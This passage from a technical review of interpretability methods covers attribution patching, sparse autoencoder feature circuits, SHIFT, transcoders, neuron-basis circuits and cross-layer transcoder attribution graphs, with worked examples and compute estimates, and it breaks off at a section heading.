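*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on this benchmark. Nikankin and colleagues' method drops edges whose scores change sign between samples of the data, reserves a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaces greedy selection with integer programming. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three versions of EAP with those of Edge Pruning, which they initialized with EAP-IG's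 scores. The table gives CMD, for which lower is better and assigning edges random scores gives about 0.7.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG, blended inputs | EAP-IG, blended activations | Edge selection | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
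| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B, easy science | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.45 | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B, easy science | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1 8B, hard science | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – | – |

No method was best in every test. Arad and colleagues single out edge selection for its CMD scores and the ensemble for its CPR scores, but the ensemble ran only on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. On the largest model's multiple-choice and science questions, plain EAP had or tied for the lowest CMD. Many of the gaps are 0.01 or 0.02, and the private multiple-choice test has only 50 questions, so the order of the best methods is uncertain. The ensemble's highest CPR, 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, means that over the range of sizes its circuits favoured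 the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does, so they do the task well but describe the model poorly.

### What the estimates can support on their own

The estimates are good enough to shortlist heads or neurons, especially when averaged over many prompt pairs. They are also good enough to choose the edges of a circuit if the researcher then tests the whole circuit by running it. This test takes one patched run per prompt, regardless of the circuit's size. On MIB, circuits chosen by gradients often did as well as those chosen by exact patches.

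Gradient estimates are not accurate enough to support a claim about a single component. On factual prompts in models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, estimates for the most important components were off by about half the range of true effects or more, even after correction. Kramár and colleagues tested how well AtP* ranks components, but not whether its estimated effect sizes are accurate. For whole layers or the whole residual stream, they suggest ordinary patching, which is exact and takes few runs because there are few components to test. GPT-2 small, for example, has 24 attention and MLP layers, so testing each once takes 24 runs.

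Showing that a component does not matter is harder, because a low score may mean the estimate missed a real effect. Kramár and colleagues use a statistical check that takes less compute than patching every component. They patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that do not. They use these differences to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, how large an effect could remain outside the 1,024 highest-ranked components. The check assumes that effects roughly add up, which is not true when backup heads are involved. Kramár and colleagues advise skipping exact patches only where neither missed components nor false alarms would matter.

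## From heads and neurons to sparse features as the things intervened on

Gradient estimates and automated search identify important heads, MLPs or neurons faster, but they do not make these components easier to understand. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things or do several unrelated jobs. For example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that one induction head also "parrots" earlier words. A circuit diagram that includes this head does not show which job it is doing on a given prompt.

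Neurons can be even harder to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a classifier of professional biographies on the language model Pythia-70M and examined the neurons that mattered most to it. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but more strongly on any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They could not tell whether it contributed more to recognising people's professions or their gender.

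The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction in activation space (a particular combination of many neurons' values), and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

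x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's activation on the current token. The vector b is constant, and the error ε is the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce. Training makes ε small and penalises the sum of the f values, which drives most of them to zero.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input activation had dimensions, but the MLP autoencoders had only 5 to 160 features active on an average token. Reconstruction errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

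They also asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features 52.8. The features most important to the biography classifier averaged 81.5, against 36.0 for its most important neurons. The raters came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found both harder to interpret.

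### Attribution patching on features

Since the sum including ε equals x exactly, researchers can substitute it for x without changing the model's output. Every feature activation then becomes a quantity on which they can intervene, and so does every error. The gradient of the metric m with respect to a feature's activation is the gradient with respect to x, projected onto the feature's direction. The attribution patching estimate is therefore

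estimated effect of feature i = (fᵢ on the other prompt − fᵢ on this prompt) × (∇ₓm · vᵢ)

Suppose a feature points along (0.6, 0.8), its activation falls from 5 to 0 between the two prompts, and the gradient is (1, −0.5). The gradient's component along the feature is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the estimated effect is −5 × 0.2 = −1.

Marks and colleagues had to hold the autoencoder's reconstruction error, ε, constant during backpropagation. Otherwise, because ε is the activation x minus its reconstruction, any change in a feature would produce an equal and opposite change in ε, and every feature's gradient would be zero. They also score ε as its own node, which shows how much of the behaviour passes through what the autoencoder failed to capture. Plain attribution patching underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between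 the original and patched values.

They tested the method on subject–verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete" rather than "managers", and the second prompt changes "athlete" to "athletes". Across four sentence structures, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Eliminating the behaviour took removing only a few features, compared with hundreds of neurons.

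The comparison is uneven because the feature circuits include error nodes. Each one is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than a single neuron. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model's performance, while removing those for the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

The circuit they read in detail was also much less faithful. To keep the number of features manageable, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and this circuit recovered only 21 percent of the model's performance. It contained two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the start of the intervening clause help move the same information to the clause's last token. The circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" shared more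 than 85 percent of these features, so Pythia-70M seems to handle the two structures similarly.

Researchers can find feature circuits without first choosing a behaviour to explain. Marks and colleagues grouped snippets of ordinary text by the model's internal state and automatically found circuits for thousands of these groups. One group contained number sequences. To continue them, the model uses some features that increment numbers in general and others that recognise a specific repeated pattern such as "A3 … A" and pass on the 3, which the model then increments. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good way to evaluate these circuits at scale.

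The amount of training required limits how far the method scales. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* notes that the method needs an autoencoder at every MLP, attention and residual layer, and that it ran into serious scaling problems on models larger than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025) adapted the method to Gemma-1 2B, a model of similar size, to study how the model infers a task from examples in the prompt.

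### SHIFT: editing a classifier through its features

Marks and colleagues then used feature circuits to fix a flawed classifier, with a method they called SHIFT. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, inspected each one, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, such as one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women.

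The table gives the classifier's accuracy on a balanced test set. Ideally, its accuracy at predicting gender would be 50 percent, which is chance. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of four, with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the help of gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
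| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no labelled examples in which gender and profession differed. They could not run SHIFT with neurons because almost none of the neurons were interpretable, so for comparison they removed the neurons most responsible for predicting gender in the balanced data. The neuron version did much worse, even though it used the balanced data.

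However, the dataset makes the task easier than it looks. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing only the 10 features in the embedding autoencoder gave 85.6 percent accuracy overall and 72.3 percent for the worst group, nearly as good as removing all 55. A classifier trained on biographies with the pronouns and gendered titles deleted reached 93.7 percent. The experiment shows that people can recognise features well enough to remove the right ones, but it is weak evidence that they need a circuit through the deeper layers to do it. The post tested only Pythia-70M, but argues that the objection also applies to the Gemma 2 experiments because it concerns the dataset.

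### Why an MLP blocks a fixed connection strength

The strength of an arrow between two features in such a circuit depends on the prompt. Suppose an earlier feature has activation z and feeds an MLP neuron that outputs max(0, z + c − 1), where c comes from the rest of the residual stream. If c is 2 on one prompt, raising z by 1 raises the output by 1. If c is −5 on another, a small rise in z does nothing. The connection has strength 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so the average, 0.5, is wrong for both.

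An MLP has thousands of neurons, and an autoencoder feature is usually a combination of many of them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. Patching shows that the connection mattered on that prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

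### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP instead of rewriting its output. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input x and researchers train it to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the activations z)

Each feature has an encoder vector e, a row of W_enc, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, a column of W_dec, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. If researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

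contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt, but the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the trained weights. If the dot product is 0.5 and feature i has activation 4, feature i contributes 2 to the input of feature j. On a prompt where feature i is inactive, it contributes nothing, but the weight is still 0.5. Layer normalisation still rescales contributions by a factor that varies with the prompt. An attention head can also carry contributions to other tokens, transforming them by its OV matrix and multiplying them by its attention weight, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as given.

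A transcoder solves the problem even though it also has a nonlinearity. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who used transcoders in the same way in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, argue that this is because the nonlinearity now sits inside a single sparse, readable feature. If feature i strongly activated feature j on one prompt, it will probably do so again unless other features counteract it, and a researcher can see which ones those are.

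The same arithmetic can show what a feature responds to without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

To avoid reading their expectations into the results, they also tried to identify some features without seeing the text that activated them. For one feature in the ninth layer, the connections pointed to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it activates on semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activated it confirmed this.

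Transcoder features were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. Replacing an MLP with either one increased the model's prediction error, but at equal sparsity transcoders increased it by the same amount or less.

### What features added to two known circuits

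Earlier researchers had found that the layer-10 MLP is important in the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small has to pick a later year, and had examined its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the MLP's most variable transcoder features back through head 9.1 to features for two-digit numbers. The layer-10 features are active for years in certain ranges, and they raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

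The researchers then kept only the k most variable features or neurons in this MLP and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added, which raises all years almost equally. The transcoder never reached the original MLP's performance. Ranking neurons by how much they vary may have put them at a disadvantage, because a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer.

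Ge and colleagues applied autoencoders and transcoders to the IOI task. Seven of the ten heads that they link to their features are also in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, including name movers 9.6 and 9.9. But the circuits for the two orders of names consisted of completely different features:

- In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", "Mary" activates a feature for an entity that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature associated with "and", and this helps the last token to find the entity that comes after it.
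- In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", "Mary" comes before "and", so that route does not work. "Mary" instead activates a feature for the main person or object in the text, and the repeated "John" suppresses the search for an entity after "and".

The difference fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the model relies more on the position of the repeated name than on its identity. A diagram of heads could not show this difference, because both routes use the same heads. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on one pair of sentences.

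When transcoders replace the MLPs and the attention weights are held fixed, each active feature has a linear effect, so Ge and colleagues can score every feature exactly with one forward and one backward pass. The scores are exact for the model with the substitutes in it, not for GPT-2 small itself. Before they could compute scores this quickly, they also had to train a transcoder for each of the 12 MLPs and 36 autoencoders on the attention outputs and the residual stream. The autoencoders alone took 20 hours each on an A100 GPU, or 30 GPU-days in total.

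### Circuits of raw neurons

This extra work is easy to justify if neurons really make poor circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. They repeated Marks and colleagues' subject–verb agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

The first concerns what counts as a neuron. An MLP computes thousands of neuron activations, then multiplies them by an output matrix to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the entries of that vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the output matrix. The MLP's nonlinearity acts on each of these separately, which makes them a more natural unit to analyze. With this change, circuits of comparable faithfulness were about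 100 times smaller, which closed most of the gap with autoencoder features.

They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass rather than ten, and this closed the rest of the gap. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. The advantage of neuron activations over MLP outputs also held when the researchers found circuits without paired prompts, and in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the 2-billion-parameter model, autoencoders with four times as many features did not make the feature circuits noticeably smaller.

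Arora and colleagues also revisited a case that Anthropic researchers had traced in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers. The model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which earlier work had generated automatically. The 23 fell into the same six groups as in the Anthropic study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

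Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These results undermine the claim that circuits need learned features to be small and faithful. Neurons also require no training and leave no error term, because they are the model's own units. The results are less informative about whether neurons are as easy to understand. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand from 257 and already knew which groups the Anthropic researchers had found, so the match is weaker evidence than Dunefsky and colleagues' blind test. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many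 neurons for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections between neurons, and it took about 100,000 of them to recover just over 80 percent of the behaviour.

None of these studies fairly compared how easy neurons and sparse features are to interpret. The neurons that Marks and colleagues' raters scored so poorly included entries of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, so the neuron activations that Arora and colleagues used might be easier to interpret. On the other hand, Llama and Gemma 2 use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two signals, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may encourage sparse activations. If so, their finding may not carry over to GPT-2 small, where Dunefsky and colleagues needed many more neurons than transcoder features on Greater-Than. Gating also means that the connection strength between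 two neurons isn't fixed, as it is between transcoder features, and has to be recomputed for each prompt.

Arora and colleagues want researchers to compare new methods for learning features with MLP neurons. They point out that the 2025 study introducing circuit tracing with cross-layer transcoders compared its features only with neurons selected by their activation rather than their effect on the output.

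## Replacement models and attribution graphs

With transcoders, the connection strength between two features is the same on every prompt, but graphs built from one transcoder per layer can be long and repetitive. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so after layer normalisation, a signal that an early layer wrote once becomes weaker in later layers. To keep the signal usable, the model has to amplify it repeatedly, and per-layer transcoders then contain a near-copy of the same feature in each layer that amplifies it.

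In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) designed a transcoder whose features can write to many layers, along with a procedure that uses it to draw a graph of the model's computation on one prompt. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for each layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) as the stream that layer ℓ reads and y(ℓ) as the output of the real MLP, the CLT computes

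a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′)

The vector a(ℓ) holds the feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of y(ℓ). JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds the feature's learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so its CLT needs 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders.

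Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features:

loss = Σ over ℓ of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ over ℓ and i of tanh( c × ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ × a_i(ℓ) )

Here ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature i's decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. The tanh function levels off at 1. It is 0.96 for an input of 2 and 0.999 for an input of 4, so the penalty roughly counts active features instead of adding up their strengths.

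Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, compared with 235 features and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

### Replacing the MLPs

To build a replacement model, researchers overwrite every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction and leave the attention heads as they are. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the match rate.

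On the other half of the prompts, the replacement model gave a different answer. Errors compound because each layer of the CLT reads a residual stream that contains the errors of earlier layers, and it was not trained on such streams. A graph of this model would often explain an output that the original model did not produce.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, then make three changes to the replacement model:

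1. Fix every attention weight at its value in the original run, which was already standard practice in this kind of analysis.
2. Fix the divisor in every layer normalisation at its value in the original run.
3. Add the reconstruction error from the original run to each MLP output, separately for each layer and token position.

If one entry of an MLP's output is 3.0 and the CLT reconstructs it as 2.8, the local replacement model adds a constant 0.2. With every entry corrected this way, its activations and logits match the original model's exactly. The match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. If a researcher changes an earlier feature, the 0.2 stays the same, although the real error might not. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it further away. They call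 it mechanistic faithfulness when the two models respond alike to changes, and this has to be tested by intervention.

### Computing the graph

Once the attention weights and divisors are fixed, the only nonlinearity left is the JumpReLU on each feature's input. Between features, the local replacement model is linear, and researchers can split each feature's input exactly into contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes:

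- a feature node for each active feature at each token position
- an embedding node for each token of the prompt
- an error node for the reconstruction error at each layer and position
- an output node for each candidate next token

The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation multiplied by a linear weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) is the sum of the contributions from every route from s to t that does not pass through another feature. Suppose a feature in layer 3 writes to the MLP outputs of layers 3 and 4, and a target in layer 5 reads the residual stream at the same token. If the feature's two decoder vectors have dot products of 0.3 and 0.2 with the target's encoder vector, the weight is 0.5. Routes through attention heads to other tokens add to the weight as they do with per-layer transcoders.

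The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, the input to the JumpReLU. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher cannot trace the graph back through them.

Computing each weight separately would take too long, so Ameisen and colleagues use a backward pass for each target node:

1. Start at the target's layer and position with its encoder vector.
2. Run backpropagation through the original model, but block gradients at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation divisors. Only residual connections and the linear parts of attention heads carry the signal.
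3. For each source feature, take the dot product of each decoder vector with the gradient at the layer it writes to, add the products and multiply by the feature's activation.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so compute for the whole graph grows linearly with the number of active features. The formula is the same product of activation and gradient as in attribution patching, but here the result is exact for the local replacement model. The approximation comes from substituting that model for the original, rather than from the gradient.

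For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and first run backward passes for the features that influence it most, so they can stop before computing the unimportant parts.

### Working one node

Suppose a target feature T has three inputs. Source P has activation 4 and weight 0.5, source Q has activation 3 and weight −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.1.

| Input to T | Arithmetic | Contribution | Share of the absolute total |
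|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| Q | 3 × (−0.2) | −0.6 | 0.22 |
| Error | constant | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The pre-activation is 2.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.5. If T's threshold is below 1.5, T is active with a value of 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues compute the shares by dividing the absolute value of each term by the sum of the absolute values, 2.7.

The shares form a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying shares along a path gives the strength of that path, so A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all:

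B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The graph has no loops, so the series ends at the longest path. If T supplies half of the output's input, P's influence on the output through T is 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37. If P also supplies 0.3 of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.67. When the graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence over them, weighting each by its probability.

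Influence has no sign because it is computed from absolute values, so Q has an influence of 0.11 through T even though it makes T less active. Taking absolute values can also exaggerate the importance of inputs that cancel. If one source contributed 10 and another −10, they would take up nearly all the shares, although their contributions sum to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues use the same matrix to compute two scores for how much of the computation the error nodes leave unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for both. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. The completeness score is more lenient because it averages the non-error share of each node's direct inputs, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

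To continue the example, suppose the remaining 0.2 of the output's input comes from an error node, and P and Q receive all their input from tokens. The replacement score is then 0.67 + 0.11 = 0.78. The completeness score is 0.90, the weighted average of 0.8 for the output (weight 1), 0.96 for T (weight 0.5), 1 for P (weight 0.67) and 1 for Q (weight 0.11).

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two steps:

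1. Rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80 percent of the total.
2. Recompute the influence in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, and keep the edges that account for 98 percent of the total.

In the example, the edge from P to T would score 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.37.

Pruning at these settings typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while completeness falls by about 20 percent. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable. They show the effect on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

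| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90 percent | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80 percent (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70 percent | 27 | 0.58 |

The score counts pruned nodes as errors. Many pruned graphs are larger than this one and have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers still have to pick out the parts they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left dull but necessary features, such as those that recognise a maths problem, out of the simplified diagrams in their case studies, so they did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain.

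### The "DAG" acronym

"Circuit Tracing" uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" as its introductory example. The 18-layer model completes it with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model probably did not memorise the acronym and has to assemble it from the words.

The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. For "Analytics", for example, these are "say _A" features, where the underscore stands for another letter. These feed into "say DA_" features and then "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of the right answer. Attention heads carry the information from each word to the last token, and MLPs there amplify it. Features that detect an acronym in progress, and an N at its start, also raise the logit.

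"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

Each step in this description stands for a supernode, a group of features that the researchers put together by hand. Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Here the word matters because it starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The "say D_" group contains six features and the "say _A" group only one. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the kinds of groups they needed.

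Features have to be grouped partly because a large cross-layer transcoder (CLT) divides concepts too finely. In a test on twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew, so training a bigger one reduces the reconstruction error but makes the grouping harder.

The description therefore depends on human judgement for both the labels and the groups. Ameisen and colleagues checked the description by suppressing groups of features in the original model.

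### Addition, where every feature can be checked

Labels are easier to verify in arithmetic, because researchers can run the model on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues recorded which features were active on each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9 while parallel paths estimate the size of the sum, and the model combines them to get 95.

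Between the features for the operands and those for the sum, there are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A short argument shows why a step like this is necessary. A feature's pre-activation f is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its pre-activation must exceed its threshold on both. If the pre-activation just adds contributions from features for the two operands, its total over these two problems equals its total over 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. It must then exceed the threshold on at least one of those as well, and the feature would wrongly be active there. Therefore, no feature can compute a general sum directly from features for the operands.

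Even in a domain as simple as addition, the researchers mislabelled features when they relied only on the text that activated them. For example, they took a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. Labels are probably less reliable in less precise domains, where nobody can list all the inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, were generally hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them by accident. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. When the researchers kept only features that were active on the addition problems, most connections became interpretable. They describe a graph that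 holds for all inputs as the goal of circuit research, but acknowledge that an attribution graph is valid only for its own prompt.

### What a graph can miss

Error nodes sometimes hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Such text is unusual, and the CLT's training data probably contained little like it. This weakness matters in practice because safety researchers are often interested in such prompts.

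The graph also shows only active features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph leaves out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Researchers therefore sometimes still need paired prompts, which attribution graphs otherwise let them avoid.

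### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

For comparison, Ameisen and colleagues built graphs with CLTs and per-layer transcoders of 10 million features each:

| Measure, and the prompt it comes from | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length ("Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:") | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score ("Examiner interviews are available via") | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score (same prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |

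These figures appear to come from one example graph of each type rather than averages. Across 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues report that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change, and that adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

For the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduces to features in layer 1. The shorter path makes the graph easier to read, and it makes the graph less likely to break off because a single missing feature can interrupt a long chain.

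However, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph does not show this. If the original model does work this way, the shorter graph describes it less accurately. The original model may take several steps to perform a computation that the CLT performs in one.

### What the training costs

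Researchers can patch any model as soon as they have its weights, whereas attribution graphs require a trained transcoder for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute for CLTs on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Time on an Nvidia H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 hours |
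| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 hours |

The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its CLT takes 18 times as much compute.

Whether this pays off depends on what researchers would otherwise patch. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter and token, so one run of the 2-billion-parameter model on a 100-token prompt takes about 4 × 10¹¹ operations. Training the CLT then takes as much compute as about 950 million such runs. The model has 26 layers, each with 8 heads and 9,216 neurons:

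| Alternative | Runs for one prompt pair | Prompt pairs that would use as much compute as the training |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every head at every position | 20,800 | about 46,000 |
| Patch every neuron at every position | about 24 million | about 40 |
| Attribution patching | equivalent of about 4 | about 240 million |

These rough figures ignore differences in how efficiently GPUs handle the two kinds of work. They suggest that a CLT will rarely save compute for finding which heads matter, and will never save compute if gradient estimates are enough.

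Building the graphs also takes compute. With 100 active features per token, a full graph of a 100-token prompt requires about 10,000 backward passes, equivalent to about 20,000 forward passes. Patching every head at every position takes almost the same amount of compute. But the graph contains the direct connections between 10,000 features, and patching each pair separately could take up to 50 million runs.

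Researchers therefore compute the edges with backward passes to save compute, but that is not why they adopted cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Ameisen and colleagues justify training CLTs on the grounds that they give simpler and more readable circuits. They also say that the same procedure would produce useful graphs with per-layer transcoders or even raw neurons. They report that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others, and they attribute this to CLTs needing fewer features in total.

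### Tools and later training methods

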